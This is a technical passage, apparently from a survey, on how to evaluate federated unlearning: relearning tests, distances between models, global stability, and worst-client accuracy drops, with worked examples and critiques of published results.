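Knowledge that a model no longer shows may still be easy to bring back. In a relearning test, the evaluator trains the unlearned model on the withdrawn data again for a few passes and measures accuracy after each one:

R_k = accuracy on the withdrawn data after k passes

A rapid recovery might mean that unlearning only hid the knowledge. Chen and Shu tested for such recovery on the blood cell data after removing a whole class. Three training passes restored the class, even in the retrained model. Planted triggers did not return after the same treatment.

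According to Chen and Shu, the recovery happens because removal resets the network's last layer, which assigns the labels, but leaves the features beneath it intact. This may be true of the unlearned models, but the retrained model had never learned the class. It probably learned the class quickly because the features it had learned from other kinds of blood cell also suit the missing one. Rapid relearning therefore does not prove that forgetting was incomplete.

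The test is whether the unlearned model relearns faster than the retrained one. Suppose the unlearned model reaches 80% after one pass and the retrained model 55%, and both reach 95% after three. The unlearned model's head start is visible after the first pass but not after the third. *Lethe* gives two standards for lasting removal: R_k should stay low, and it should stay close to the retrained model's value. Only the second makes sense, provided that the retrained model gets the same extra training.

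A stricter version would be to train both models on half of the withdrawn data and test them on the other half. If the unlearned model improves more than the retrained one on the second half, it has probably kept some knowledge of the client.

### Distances between models

Some studies measure the distance between the parameters of the unlearned model, θ_u, and those of the retrained model, θ_r. They usually use the Euclidean distance ‖θ_u − θ_r‖, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences. Hayes and colleagues point out that nobody knows how small this distance should be, and that two networks with very different parameters can compute the same function, for example when they have the same neurons in a different order.

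Gao and colleagues measured how far the CIFAR-10 model's parameters moved during unlearning. Ordinary training with the participant still present moved them by 1.55, and FedEraser moved them by 1.52. Full retraining moved them by 29, while a method that only adds noise moved them by 334. Used as a test for unlearning, this distance would have failed to detect most of the unlearning methods and would have scored noise far above retraining.

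Distance to the retrained model is not a much better measure, because the original model, without any unlearning, can score better than FedEraser's. Across *Lethe*'s classification tasks, the original model was on average 0.35 from a model retrained with the same seed, while FedEraser's was 0.73 away.

Outputs are a better basis for comparison. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to each label c:

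KL = sum over c of p_u(c) · log(p_u(c) / p_r(c))

This measure is zero if the unlearned model's probabilities p_u equal the retrained model's p_r. In *Lethe*, its average for classification was 0.040 for the original model and 0.004 for FedRecovery, so FedRecovery brought the model's behaviour closer to that of the retrained model. But FedRecovery also had the highest membership score on the blood cells.

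### What the tests can refute

| Test | Result that counts against forgetting | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated membership inference | The attack tells unlearned models from retrained ones, in either direction | A stronger attack might succeed |
| Planted trigger | It works clearly more often than on retrained models | Ordinary records may remain |
| Relearning | The unlearned model recovers the data faster than retrained ones | Some traces may not speed up learning |
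| Output distance | It exceeds the distance between two retrained models | A few memorised records may not affect the average |
| Parameter distance | None by itself | Nearly everything |

Tests that find no trace of the removed data do not prove that the model has forgotten it. If unlearning and retraining produced the same distribution of models, even the best possible attack could only guess. But an attack's failure to beat guessing shows that the distributions are the same only if that attack is the best possible one, and nobody knows what that is for a given unlearning method. A score of 0.5 is evidence only about the attack, the number of reference models and the examples that the evaluator used.

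## Measuring global stability

A model can pass some tests for forgetting because it no longer works, as happened with gradient ascent on the blood cell data. The evaluator therefore also measures global stability, or how little the model's overall performance changes through unlearning. The result depends heavily on which clients' data are used to measure overall performance.

### The metric S

Shao and colleagues measure stability on the data of all the original clients, including those that have left. Let G be the average error over all of them, with their original weights:

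G(w) = sum of p_i · f_i(w) over all original clients

If w_all is the set of parameters with the lowest G, the stability of an unlearned model w_u is

S = E[G(w_u)] − G(w_all)

where E is again the average over the randomness in unlearning. The verification metric V has the same form but covers only the remaining clients.

As with V, Shao and colleagues use accuracy instead of error in their experiments:

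S = accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the unlearned model

A positive S means a loss of accuracy. Like V, this version can be negative, for example when recovery training improves a model that had not finished learning.

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Right to be Forgotten*, keep the metric and add an interpretation. If the unlearned model has a smaller S than the retrained model, they conclude that it better preserves the system's overall performance. That conclusion is safe only if the difference comes from the remaining clients.

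### Splitting S into two parts

With P again the withdrawn clients' total share of the data, each remaining client's original weight is p_i = (1 − P) · p′_i. Substituting this into G gives

G(w) = (1 − P) · F(w) + P · H(w)

where F is the average error over the remaining clients, as before, and H is the average error on the withdrawn data. The accuracy version of S splits in the same way:

S = (1 − P) · (drop on remaining data) + P · (drop on withdrawn data)

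Suppose the withdrawn client held a tenth of the data. After unlearning, accuracy on the remaining clients' data is unchanged, and accuracy on the withdrawn data falls from 90% to 40%. Then

S = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5 points

Global accuracy has dropped by five points, but average accuracy for the remaining clients is unchanged. If a model retrained without the withdrawn data also scores 40% on that data, the drop is a necessary result of forgetting.

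A very different model could have the same S. If unlearning left accuracy on the withdrawn data at 90% and lowered the remaining clients' accuracy by 5.6 points, S would again be about five, even though the model might have forgotten nothing and would have harmed those clients.

*Lethe* contains a real example of this split. On the radiology questions, retraining lowered accuracy on the withdrawn client's data by 25.5 points but raised it on the remaining data from 47% to 48.5%. Chen and Shu used eight to twelve clients for each set of questions, so if the clients held equal amounts of data, overall accuracy fell by one or two points even though accuracy rose on the remaining clients' data.

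### Whose data to test on

Evaluators use three kinds of test data: data from all the original clients, data from the remaining clients only, and a common test set that belongs to no client.

*Beyond Right to be Forgotten* argues that testing on all the original clients captures wider effects on the system and on the model's ability to generalise. But the paper measures each client's error on its local data, which the original model trained on. Part of the drop in performance on the withdrawn data therefore comes from forgetting memorised records, which is the purpose of unlearning. The measure is also hard to use outside a simulation, because an operator who has honoured the withdrawal should no longer have access to the data.

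Testing the model on data from the remaining clients shows how well it serves the people who will go on using it. The evaluator should use examples that those clients held back from training. Recovery rounds train the model on the clients' training data again, so accuracy on that data can rise through memorisation while accuracy on new patients falls. Tests for forgetting need the removed client's training examples instead.

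A shared test set makes results easier to compare between papers, but the score depends on the test set's mix of classes. In Shao and colleagues' separate check on forgetting, retraining erased a class that only the withdrawn clients held. On CIFAR-10's standard test set, where each class makes up a tenth of the images, this lowers the score by 7.7 points, although none of the remaining clients has images of that class. If the class made up 1% of the test set, the same loss would lower the score by less than a point.

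A "global" test set can also consist of the original clients' data. In *Lethe*'s experiment on cleaning up CT scans, ten patients served as the clients. For the original model, the retrained model and all ten unlearned models, the test score equals a tenth of the withdrawn patient's score plus nine tenths of the remaining patients' score, to within 0.01 decibels. For the retrained model, 0.1 × 24.66 + 0.9 × 25.19 = 25.14, the score Chen and Shu report. The test set was therefore almost certainly the pooled scans of all ten patients, with P at 0.1.

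The main stability figure should therefore be accuracy on held-out data from the remaining clients, with accuracy on the withdrawn data reported separately as part of the forgetting gap. A common test set is also useful if the evaluator gives its class mix. This test set matters more when the operator expects new clients who resemble the one that left, since a hospital that joins next year may have tuberculosis patients too. A study that reports S over all the original clients should also report P and both parts of the split.

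### Why one reference is not enough

The evaluator should compare the unlearned model with both the original and the retrained model. The table makes both comparisons for some of Chen and Shu's results on the blood cells. The first two columns give accuracy in percent, and the last two give the difference on the remaining data in percentage points. FUSED retrains small add-on modules to overwrite what the model learned from the withdrawn client, and FedDNI adds structured noise and then restores the model.

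| Model | Withdrawn | Remaining | Against original | Against retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.5 | 64.2 | 0 | +3.8 |
| Retrained | 40.7 | 60.4 | −3.8 | 0 |
| FedQUIT | 35.0 | 61.4 | −2.8 | +1.0 |
| FUSED | 48.9 | 66.3 | +2.1 | +5.9 |
| FedDNI | 49.4 | 66.5 | +2.3 | +6.1 |

FedQUIT leaves the remaining clients 2.8 points below the original model and one point above the retrained model. Retraining would have lowered their results by 3.8 points, so the loss under FedQUIT probably comes from the withdrawal rather than the method. The operator needs the comparison with the original model to tell the remaining clients what to expect, and the comparison with the retrained model to judge the method.

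FedDNI and FUSED look best on stability. Both score higher than the original model on the remaining and the withdrawn data, so their S is negative whatever the withdrawn client's share, while the retrained model's S is at least 3.8. But their scores on the withdrawn data show no forgetting, since they are slightly above the original model's and more than eight points above the retrained model's.

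Chen and Shu report a standard deviation of 1.2 points for the retrained models' accuracy on the remaining data, but they don't report one for the original model. With three seeds, part of the 3.8-point drop in accuracy after retraining could be due to chance.

The radiology questions show why an evaluator should also calculate what a constant answer would score before relying on any stability figure. Weight negation and projected gradient ascent both leave a model that scores 15.7% on the withdrawn questions and 47.6% on the remaining ones, and the second score is the same for every seed. Like the ruined classifiers, these models probably give the same answer every time. The original model scored 47% on the remaining questions, so a model that no longer used the images would appear perfectly stable.

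### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Shao and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and removed three of them. The table gives accuracy in percent and S, calculated from the accuracies, in percentage points.

| Model | All original clients | S | Remaining clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.6 | 0 | not reported |
| Retrained | 61.18 | 2.42 | 63.99 |
| Unlearned | 62.10 | 1.50 | 63.57 |

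The paper's table lists the unlearned model's S as 1.42, but 63.6 − 62.10 is 1.50. Rounding doesn't explain the difference. If 63.6 is a rounded figure, the true value is between 63.55 and 63.65, so S is between 1.45 and 1.55. The error is small and doesn't change the order of the models.

The unlearned model beats retraining by 0.92 points on all the original clients, but it is 0.42 points worse on the clients that stayed. Its lead must therefore come from the withdrawn data. If the three clients held 30% of the data, and x is the unlearned model's lead there, then

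0.92 = 0.7 × (−0.42) + 0.3 · x

and x is about four points. The retrained model would score roughly 55% on the withdrawn data and the unlearned model 59%. With a share of 20% the lead would be about six points, and with 40% about three.

So the better stability score amounts to a positive forgetting gap. A gap of that size might be harmless, or it might mean that some of the withdrawn clients' influence remains. It could also be due to chance, since there is no baseline spread to compare it with. The remaining clients did not benefit in any of these cases.

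The unchanged original model would have scored better than both on this measure. A method can get a smaller S than retraining by forgetting less, so a small S counts in its favour only when accuracy on the remaining data is also higher.

### How heterogeneity changes the target

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues removed clients holding 38% of the data and varied how much the clients differed. The table shows S for full retraining. The last column shows how far accuracy on the withdrawn data would have had to drop to account for all of S if accuracy on the remaining data had not changed.

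| Heterogeneity | S of retraining | Implied drop on withdrawn data |
|---|---|---|
| High | 8.24 | 21.7 |
| Medium | 3.45 | 9.1 |
| Low | 0.26 | 0.7 |

The less the remaining clients' data overlap with the withdrawn data, the larger S becomes, even though retraining has done exactly what it should.

S therefore cannot have a fixed pass mark. An S of 3 would be close to the target at medium heterogeneity. With similar clients, it would mean the method had damaged the model. With very different clients, it would be more than five points below retraining's S, which could mean the model still performs about 14 points too well on the withdrawn data.

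### Two leads and a row of zeros

*Beyond Right to be Forgotten* reports overall accuracy and accuracy on the remaining clients side by side, so readers can apply the split to its results. It tests news classification and CIFAR-100, each at three levels of heterogeneity, and removes three clients. Its method pays selected remaining clients to take part in unlearning. The table shows some of the differences from retraining, in percentage points, all at the highest heterogeneity.

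| Task and method | Overall | Remaining clients |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, paid participation | +6.23 | +8.82 |
| CIFAR-100, MoDe | −5.49 | +2.24 |
| News, paid participation | −1.37 | −1.92 |
| News, MoDe | −7.22 | +2.40 |

The 6.23-point lead is the paper's main result for stability. Unlike the lead in the CIFAR-10 experiment, it comes almost entirely from the remaining clients. With P at 0.3, they contribute 0.7 × 8.82 ≈ 6.17 points. But their 8.82-point lead over retraining suggests that the retrained model, at 50.37%, had not finished learning.

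MoDe, an unlearning method that gradually weakens the withdrawn clients' contribution, shows the reverse. In all six settings, it scores higher than the retrained model on the remaining clients but 5 to 8 points lower overall, so the loss must be on the withdrawn clients' data. If those clients held 30% to 50% of the data, MoDe scored 13 to 30 points below the retrained model on their share, which is severe over-forgetting. A reader who saw only the overall figure might conclude that MoDe had damaged the model for everyone.

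The paper lists FedEraser's difference from retraining as 0.00 on all three measures in all six settings. Even two retrained models would not agree that closely. These eighteen zeros are unlikely to be measurements, so they aren't evidence that FedEraser matches retraining on stability.

### Do forgetting and stability conflict?

Shao and colleagues argue that a federation has to trade forgetting against stability. In their theory, this is true, because a model can reach V = 0 only by having exactly the parameters w*. Its stability is then

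S = G(w*) − G(w_all)

Both terms depend only on the clients' data, so no unlearning method can reach V = 0 and get a smaller S.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter w and two clients with equal amounts of data. The client that remains has error (w − 1)², and the client that withdraws has error (w + 1)². The original model minimizes the average error, w² + 1, so it has w = 0. The remaining client's error is lowest at w = 1. Moving w from 0 to 1 lowers that error from 1 to 0 but raises the withdrawn client's error from 1 to 4. The average rises from 1 to 2, and S is 1.

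Under this split, the remaining client contributes 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 to S and the withdrawn client contributes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The remaining clients' part of S can never be positive, because w* is by definition the best point for them on average. In the theory, then, forgetting a client conflicts only with continuing to serve that client. S also shrinks quickly as the withdrawn client's share of the data, P, gets smaller. In this example S equals 4P², which is 1 when the withdrawn client held half the data and 0.04 when it held a tenth.

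On the blood cell images, retraining seems to have lowered the remaining clients' accuracy by 3.8 points. The theory rules out such a drop for w*, but it compares the best possible parameters. A real retrained model learns from fewer examples than the original and may do worse on new images for that reason. Forgetting then lowers the remaining clients' accuracy, and an operator has more reason to worry about the conflict between forgetting and stability.

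### A bound that fails

Shao and colleagues also try to calculate how incomplete forgetting must remain after a given number of training steps. Their Lemma 5.6 gives a lower bound on V, but the bound is wrong as stated in the latest version of the paper, from June 2024.

The one-parameter example is enough to show this. Start from the original model at w = 0 and take ten exact gradient steps on the remaining client's error, at the learning rate of 0.05 that the lemma prescribes. Each step is

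w_new = w − 0.05 · 2(w − 1)

and cuts the distance to 1 by a tenth. After ten steps the distance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and V is its square, about 0.12. With only one remaining client, there is no heterogeneity among those that stay. The lemma's bound for this case is 0.9, so V is far below its supposed minimum.

The mistake is in the appendix proof, where one term subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient. A lower bound on the whole expression requires an upper bound on that gradient, but the proof uses a lower bound, which reverses the inequality. The error carries over to Theorem 5.10, which bounds V and S together. In the example, S is about 0.42 after ten steps, so V + S is about 0.55, below the theorem's minimum of about 3.73.

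A simpler bound survives. If every error function curves upwards at a rate of at least μ, then V is at least μ/2 times the squared distance from the model to w*, and S is at least μ/2 times the squared distance to w_all. No model can be close to both points unless they are close to each other, which gives

V + S ≥ (μ/4) · ‖w* − w_all‖²

In the example, μ is 2 and the two points are 1 apart, so the minimum is 0.5. The model at w = 0.5, halfway between the points, reaches this minimum. The bound is close to zero when the clients are alike, which is consistent with retraining's small S at low heterogeneity.

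An operator therefore has to decide how to balance V against S. *Beyond Right to be Forgotten* has the server minimise a weighted sum of V, S and its payments to clients, with equal weights on V and S by default. Ignoring payments, equal weights in the one-parameter example would put the model at w = 0.5, halfway back to the original. This would be hard to defend to a client that has asked the federation to forget its data.

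The paper's scheme can, however, lower S more acceptably by changing how much each remaining client contributes. When hospital C leaves, the server could raise hospital D's weight from 0.06 to 0.30, so that the model keeps more of its ability to recognise tuberculosis without using any of C's scans. Hospitals A and B might lose some accuracy as a result. The model would probably also do better on C's scans than an ordinary retrained model, even though none of C's influence remained. To avoid mistaking this for incomplete forgetting, the evaluator has to retrain the baseline with the same new weights.

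## Measuring the worst-client accuracy drop

An operator would think of raising hospital D's weight only after noticing that D was losing accuracy. Global stability may not show this loss, since D holds only 500 of the 8,500 scans that remain after C withdraws. The third measurement is therefore the largest accuracy loss among the remaining clients, with each client measured separately.

### The drop and the excess drop

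For each remaining client i, the evaluator measures three accuracies on the same held-out test set from that client: o_i for the original model, u_i for the unlearned model and r_i for the retrained models, averaged over seeds. The client's drop is

d_i = o_i − u_i

and the worst-client accuracy drop is the largest d_i among the remaining clients. Each drop has two parts:

d_i = (o_i − r_i) + (r_i − u_i)

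The worst-client accuracy drop has two parts. The first is the accuracy loss that retraining would also have caused. The second is the excess drop, which comes from the unlearning method. Either part can be negative.

The table shows five invented clients, with accuracies in percent and drops in percentage points.

| Client | Test examples | Original | Unlearned | Retrained | Drop | Excess drop |
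|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 90 | 91 | 91 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 900 | 80 | 79 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 100 | 75 | 45 | 60 | 30 | 15 |

Average accuracy, weighted by test examples, rises from 87.35% to 87.36%, a net gain of one correct answer in 10,000. The model gets 40 more answers right at client 1, 9 fewer at client 4 and 30 fewer at client 5, where it now gets most cases wrong. The unweighted average falls by six points, from 83.6% to 77.6%, but it would fall just as far if every client lost six points.

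Retraining would have cost client 5 half of its 30 points. A better unlearning method might have saved the other half.

The client with the largest drop may not have the largest excess. Suppose retraining had left client 5 at 46% and raised client 4 to 84%, because the withdrawn client's data had conflicted with client 4's. Client 5 would still have the largest drop, but only one point of it would be excess. Client 4 would have a drop of one point and an excess of five. The evaluator should report both maxima and name the client with each. The operator needs the largest drop to know which client might leave next, and the largest excess to judge the method.

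### Why subtracting two maxima is not enough

Many studies don't report results for the worst client. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, for example, uses 64 clients but gives accuracy on the remaining data as a single figure. *Beyond Right to be Forgotten* reports the largest drop among the seven clients that remain after three withdraw. The table gives this drop in percentage points for retraining and three other methods. One of these, QuickDrop, unlearns with small synthetic summaries of the clients' data. The other two, in the last two columns, pay clients to take part in unlearning, either at one rate for everyone or at rates that depend on their data.

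| Task | α | Retraining | QuickDrop | Equal rates | Tailored rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.2 | 7.54 | 9.56 | 2.00 | 1.56 |
| News | 0.5 | 11.05 | 13.34 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| News | 0.8 | 8.49 | 10.49 | 1.11 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 9.62 | 12.06 | 4.06 | 3.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 8.00 | 10.26 | 4.00 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8 | 5.00 | 7.21 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Retraining alone lowered the worst-hit client's accuracy by between 5 and 11 points. Most of the 13.34-point loss under QuickDrop on the news task was due to the withdrawal rather than to QuickDrop itself.

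The paper itself compares methods by subtracting the worst client drop under retraining from the worst under each method, which gives 2.29 points for QuickDrop in that setting. The largest excess drop for any one client is at least that big. No client lost more than 11.05 points under retraining, so the client that lost 13.34 points under QuickDrop lost at least 2.29 more than it would have under retraining, and another client's excess could be larger.

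If a method's worst drop is smaller than retraining's, subtracting one from the other gives no useful information about the excess. Suppose retraining lowers client X's accuracy by ten points and raises client Y's by four, while the unlearning method lowers both by three. The method's worst drop is three points, compared with ten for retraining, but Y's accuracy is seven points lower than it would be under retraining. There could be a client like Y under both payment schemes in any of the six settings.

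A weak baseline can also make excess drops look too small. On CIFAR-100 at α = 0.2, the retrained model had probably not finished learning, so some of its 9.62-point worst drop may come from too little training.

### Which clients are likely to lose most

Even perfect retraining can harm a client, because the model shifts to fit the remaining data. The one-parameter example used for global stability can show this with four clients that hold equal amounts of data. The withdrawing client and one similar client have error (w + 1)², and the other two have error (w − 1)². The original model is at w = 0, where every client's error is 1.

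After the withdrawal, the best point for the three remaining clients is w = 1/3, which is where retraining ends up. The lookalike's error rises to 1.78, while the other two clients' errors fall to 0.44 each and the average falls from 1 to 0.89. If an unlearning method overshoots to w = 1/2, the lookalike's error reaches 2.25, an excess of 0.47 over retraining.

Shao and colleagues saw this pattern on CIFAR-10, with ten clients that each held four of the ten classes. When clients 8 and 9 withdrew, the largest accuracy losses were for clients 1 and 3, whose data was similar to that of the withdrawn clients. The result comes from only one withdrawal, but it fits the mechanism in the example.

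*Beyond Right to be Forgotten* turns the idea into a bound. It represents each client's data by an average feature vector μ_i and limits the rise in that client's error:

rise in error ≤ C · ‖μ_i − μ‖² + δ_i

Here μ is the weighted average of the vectors of the clients taking part in unlearning, C is a constant, and δ_i accounts for the gap between the original model and the best model for client i alone. When a client withdraws, μ moves away from its data, so the bound rises for similar clients. A higher upper bound doesn't prove that those clients will lose more. Still, before unlearning starts, an operator could use these distances to list clients to watch.

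Small clients whose data resemble the withdrawn clients' data need particular attention. In the paper's news experiment at α = 0.2, clients 3 and 9 each held 0.19% of the remaining data. Client 3's data were closer to the withdrawn clients' data (a distance of 0.16, against 0.36 for client 9). Under the tailored payments, client 9 took part in unlearning and client 3 did not. The paper notes that selective participation may reduce computation, but selective participation can also exclude a vulnerable client from the training that might protect it.

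*FedShard* (2025) argues that a large drop is unfair to a remaining client whose data match the withdrawn client's, because the remaining client's data are still in the system. This is a good argument against any drop beyond what perfect retraining would cause. It is weaker against the whole drop, because even perfect retraining leaves that kind of data with a smaller share of the total.

### Capping every client's loss

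Shao and colleagues propose to limit the harm during unlearning itself. Their method minimises the average error F over the remaining clients, subject to a cap ε on each client's loss:

minimise F(w) subject to f_i(w) − f_i(w_o) ≤ ε for every remaining client i

where w_o is the original model. In each round, every participating client measures how much its error has risen, r_i = f_i(w) − f_i(w_o). The algorithm then puts extra weight on the clients with the largest rises:

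extra weight of client i = Λ · exp(r_i) / (1 + sum of exp(r_j) over the remaining clients)

The constant Λ limits the total extra weight. The algorithm stops when the largest rise is no greater than ε.

As printed, this stopping rule ends the process too early. The algorithm starts from the original model, where every r_i is zero, and checks those values at the end of the first round. Zero is within any reasonable cap, so the algorithm would stop after one round of ordinary training on the remaining clients. The experiments presumably used a different rule. A working rule should stop the algorithm only when the model also passes a test for forgetting.

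Choosing the level of the cap is also difficult. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Shao and colleagues allowed each client to lose up to 20 percentage points, which is a lot for a hospital. For the five invented clients, a 20-point cap would rule out the unlearned model but accept the retrained one, which lowers client 5's accuracy by 15 points. A 10-point cap would rule out both, so a method could satisfy it only by departing from ordinary retraining.

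The operator would then have to accept less complete forgetting or give client 5 more weight, as with hospital D. A cap on the excess drop would avoid this conflict, but the operator would need a retrained model to apply it. Shao and colleagues judge their capped method by a score for how evenly the losses are spread, and that score can improve even if the worst client loses just as much.

### Client-by-client results in pFedUL

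*pFedUL*, which studies personalised federated learning, reports the fullest per-client figures. In the relevant experiment, 20 clients shared most of a network, but each kept its own final layer, which assigns the labels. One client withdrew, and the paper divides each remaining client's accuracy after unlearning by its accuracy before. The table shows how these ratios varied across the 19 clients on CIFAR-10.

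| Method | Lowest ratio | Middle half of clients | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| pFedUL | 0.961 | 0.968–0.982 | 0.993 |
| FedEraser, adapted | 0.821 | not reported | 0.918 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.742 | 0.793–0.871 | 0.923 |

For a client at the original average accuracy of 85.3%, the lowest ratios would mean losses of about 3, 15 and 22 percentage points. The actual losses could differ, because the ratio depends on the client's starting accuracy. For example, a client that falls from 90% to 80% loses more points than one that falls from 50% to 43%, but has a higher ratio.

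The range supports the paper's claim that pFedUL's good average does not hide a badly hit client. But part of pFedUL's advantage comes from a final step in which the remaining clients retrain their own layers, which the adapted methods did not get. Without this step, pFedUL's average ratio fell from 0.975 to 0.948, still well above theirs. The paper also gives retraining a reference score of 1.00 without reporting its per-client results, so readers can't calculate the excess drops.

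The FedEraser figures also conflict with the paper's averages. The remaining clients' average accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.5%, which is 93.2% of the original value, yet reportedly no client kept more than 91.8% of its accuracy. The share kept on average can't exceed the highest share kept by any client, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from different runs or test data.

### From worst-case training to the worst 10%

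The idea of judging a federation by its worst-served client comes from research on training. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) pointed out that ordinary training weights clients by how much data they have, but the model's eventual users may be a different mix. In one example, most of the training data come from expensive phones popular with technical users, while most phones in use belong to other people.

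They therefore train the model for the least favourable mix. If L_k is the error on client k's data, the quantity to minimise is

max over λ of (λ_1·L_1 + λ_2·L_2 + … + λ_p·L_p)

where the weights λ are non-negative and add up to 1. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term. If every mix is possible, the maximum therefore puts all the weight on the client with the highest error.

They prove that minimizing the average loss can leave a client worse off than necessary, even with unlimited data. Suppose that every example looks the same, client 1's examples always have label 1, and client 2's have label 0 or 1 equally often. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both gives label 1 a probability of 3/4. Client 2's cross-entropy (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) is then 0.84. A model that gave each label a probability of 1/2 would have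 a cross-entropy of 0.69 on both clients.

*Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) also treats the mix of clients as unknown and notes that the true weights may differ from the clients' shares of the data. The same caution applies to the five clients' weighted average, because client 5 might supply 1% of the test examples but a much larger share of future patients.

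Evaluating unlearning requires the change in each client's accuracy as well as its level. A client that scores 50% both before and after a withdrawal may be the worst served, but unlearning has not harmed it. It is useful to report both the lowest accuracy after unlearning and the largest drop, since they may belong to different clients.

With thousands of clients, the worst one is hard to measure, and Mohri and colleagues recommend working with clusters of clients instead. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) explains that phones and similar devices typically hold only a few hundred examples each, and that the theoretical guarantee depends on the client with the fewest examples.

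Another solution is to average over the worst-served clients. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019) reports accuracy for the worst 10% of devices alongside the overall average, the best 10% and the variance. For unlearning, an evaluator can average the drops of the 10% of clients that lost the most accuracy, and do the same for the excess drops. With fewer than 20 clients, the worst 10% is at most one client, so the average adds nothing to the single worst-client drop.

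### A worst client with no real harm

The largest of many noisy measurements is usually too large. Suppose unlearning does no real harm to any of 50 clients, each with 100 test examples, but random differences between the two models still flip 10% of the answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right.

Each example then adds 1 to a client's count of lost answers with probability 0.05, subtracts 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The change per example has mean zero and variance 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Over 100 independent examples the variance is 10, so the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.16 answers, which equals 3.16 percentage points.

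If the drops follow a normal distribution, the probability that all 50 stay below x is

Φ(x / 3.16)^50

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This equals one half when Φ is 0.986, which gives x ≈ 7.0. The expected maximum is slightly higher, at 2.25 standard deviations or 7.1 points. An evaluator would therefore typically report a worst-client drop of about seven points for a method that had harmed nobody.

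The table gives the expected worst drop, in percentage points, for other numbers of clients and test examples, again with 10% of answers flipping and no real change.

| Clients | 100 examples each | 400 examples each | 1,000 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found the same problem in measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups of people. They divided 5,000 simulated people evenly among 5 to 150 groups and tested six such measures, including the largest deviation from the average. All six overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. Two federations with equally harmless unlearning could therefore have different measured worst-client drops only because one has more clients.

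Unequal test sets cause another distortion, because results are noisiest for small clients. If 10% of answers flipped with no real change in accuracy, the measured accuracy change for client 5 in the earlier example would have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, against 0.5 for client 1. Client 5 would rank worst about 40% of the time, twice as often as if all five test sets were the same size. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) warns more generally that differences in sample size can exaggerate or hide disparities between groups.

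Published per-client results may rest on very few test examples. The 26-point loss at client 9 in Huang and colleagues' image task was probably six images out of 23. In *Beyond Right to be Forgotten*, nine of the 18 worst drops for retraining and the two payment schemes are whole numbers of percentage points. Whole numbers would be rare if clients had thousands of test examples but common if they had 100, 50 or 20. If the worst-hit clients had 100 test examples each, a one-point difference between the payment schemes would be a single example.

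### Using the same examples and several seeds

The easiest precaution is to test both models on the same examples. If the evaluator drew a fresh sample of 100 examples for each model, a client with a true accuracy of 80% on both would have a drop with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and the expected worst drop among 50 clients would be 12.7 points. With the same 100 examples for both models, 10% of which flip between correct and incorrect, the expected worst drop is 7.1 points.

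Each client has to keep its test set fixed and record which answers changed. If b answers went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the drop and its standard error are

d = (b − c) / n

se = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose 34 of client 5's 100 test answers changed from right to wrong and 4 changed from wrong to right. Its accuracy drop is 30 points, with a standard error of 5.4 points. The client only needs to send the server these two counts and the number of test examples, so its test data can stay on the client.

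Repeating the experiment with several seeds reduces the noise further, as long as the evaluator averages each client's drop over the seeds before taking the maximum. If the flips are independent between seeds, five seeds lower the expected worst drop from 7.1 points to 3.2. Taking the maximum in each run and then averaging would leave it at 7.1. The extra runs require more original and unlearned models, and more retrained models to measure the excess drop. They also can't correct an unrepresentative test set, because every run uses the same 100 examples.

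The evaluator can use the retrained models to estimate how large the worst excess drop would be by chance. The evaluator treats one of five retrained models as the unlearned model, compares it with the average of the other four at every client, and records the largest excess. Repeating this for each model gives five worst excesses unrelated to unlearning. The evaluator should then compare the unlearned model with groups of four retrained models in the same way.

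This check needs no extra training, but with only five values, a harmless method would still exceed all of them about one time in six. To reduce that to one in 20, the evaluator would need 19 retrained models.

### An interval for the largest drop

A report should also give an interval for the largest true drop. For 50 clients, an approximate 95% interval runs from

L = largest value of d_i − 3.29 · se_i

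to

U = largest value of d_i + 1.96 · se_i

The two multipliers differ because the limits can fail in different ways. L is too high if noise raises any one of the 50 clients' lower limits too far, so the evaluator has to divide the permitted 2.5% error among all of them. U only has to hold for the client with the largest true drop.

If the worst observed drop is 7 points and every standard error is 3.16, the interval runs from about −3 to 13 points. It includes zero, as it should when no client has been harmed. The observed drop must exceed 10.4 points here for L to be above zero. For L to be above zero with an observed drop of 5 points, each client would need about 430 test examples, more than many phones could supply.

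With only five clients, the multiplier for L is 2.58, which gives client 5's 30-point loss an interval of about 16 to 41 points. The harm is therefore real, but its size is uncertain. When only a few answers flip, the normal approximation is poor, so an exact test of whether b is larger than c is safer.

A common shortcut is the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws each client's test examples at random and recalculates the maximum. But the redrawn results contain the original noise plus the noise from redrawing, so their standard deviation is about 4.5 points instead of 3.16. With 50 clients and no real change, the average bootstrap maximum would be about 10 points, further from zero than the observed 7.

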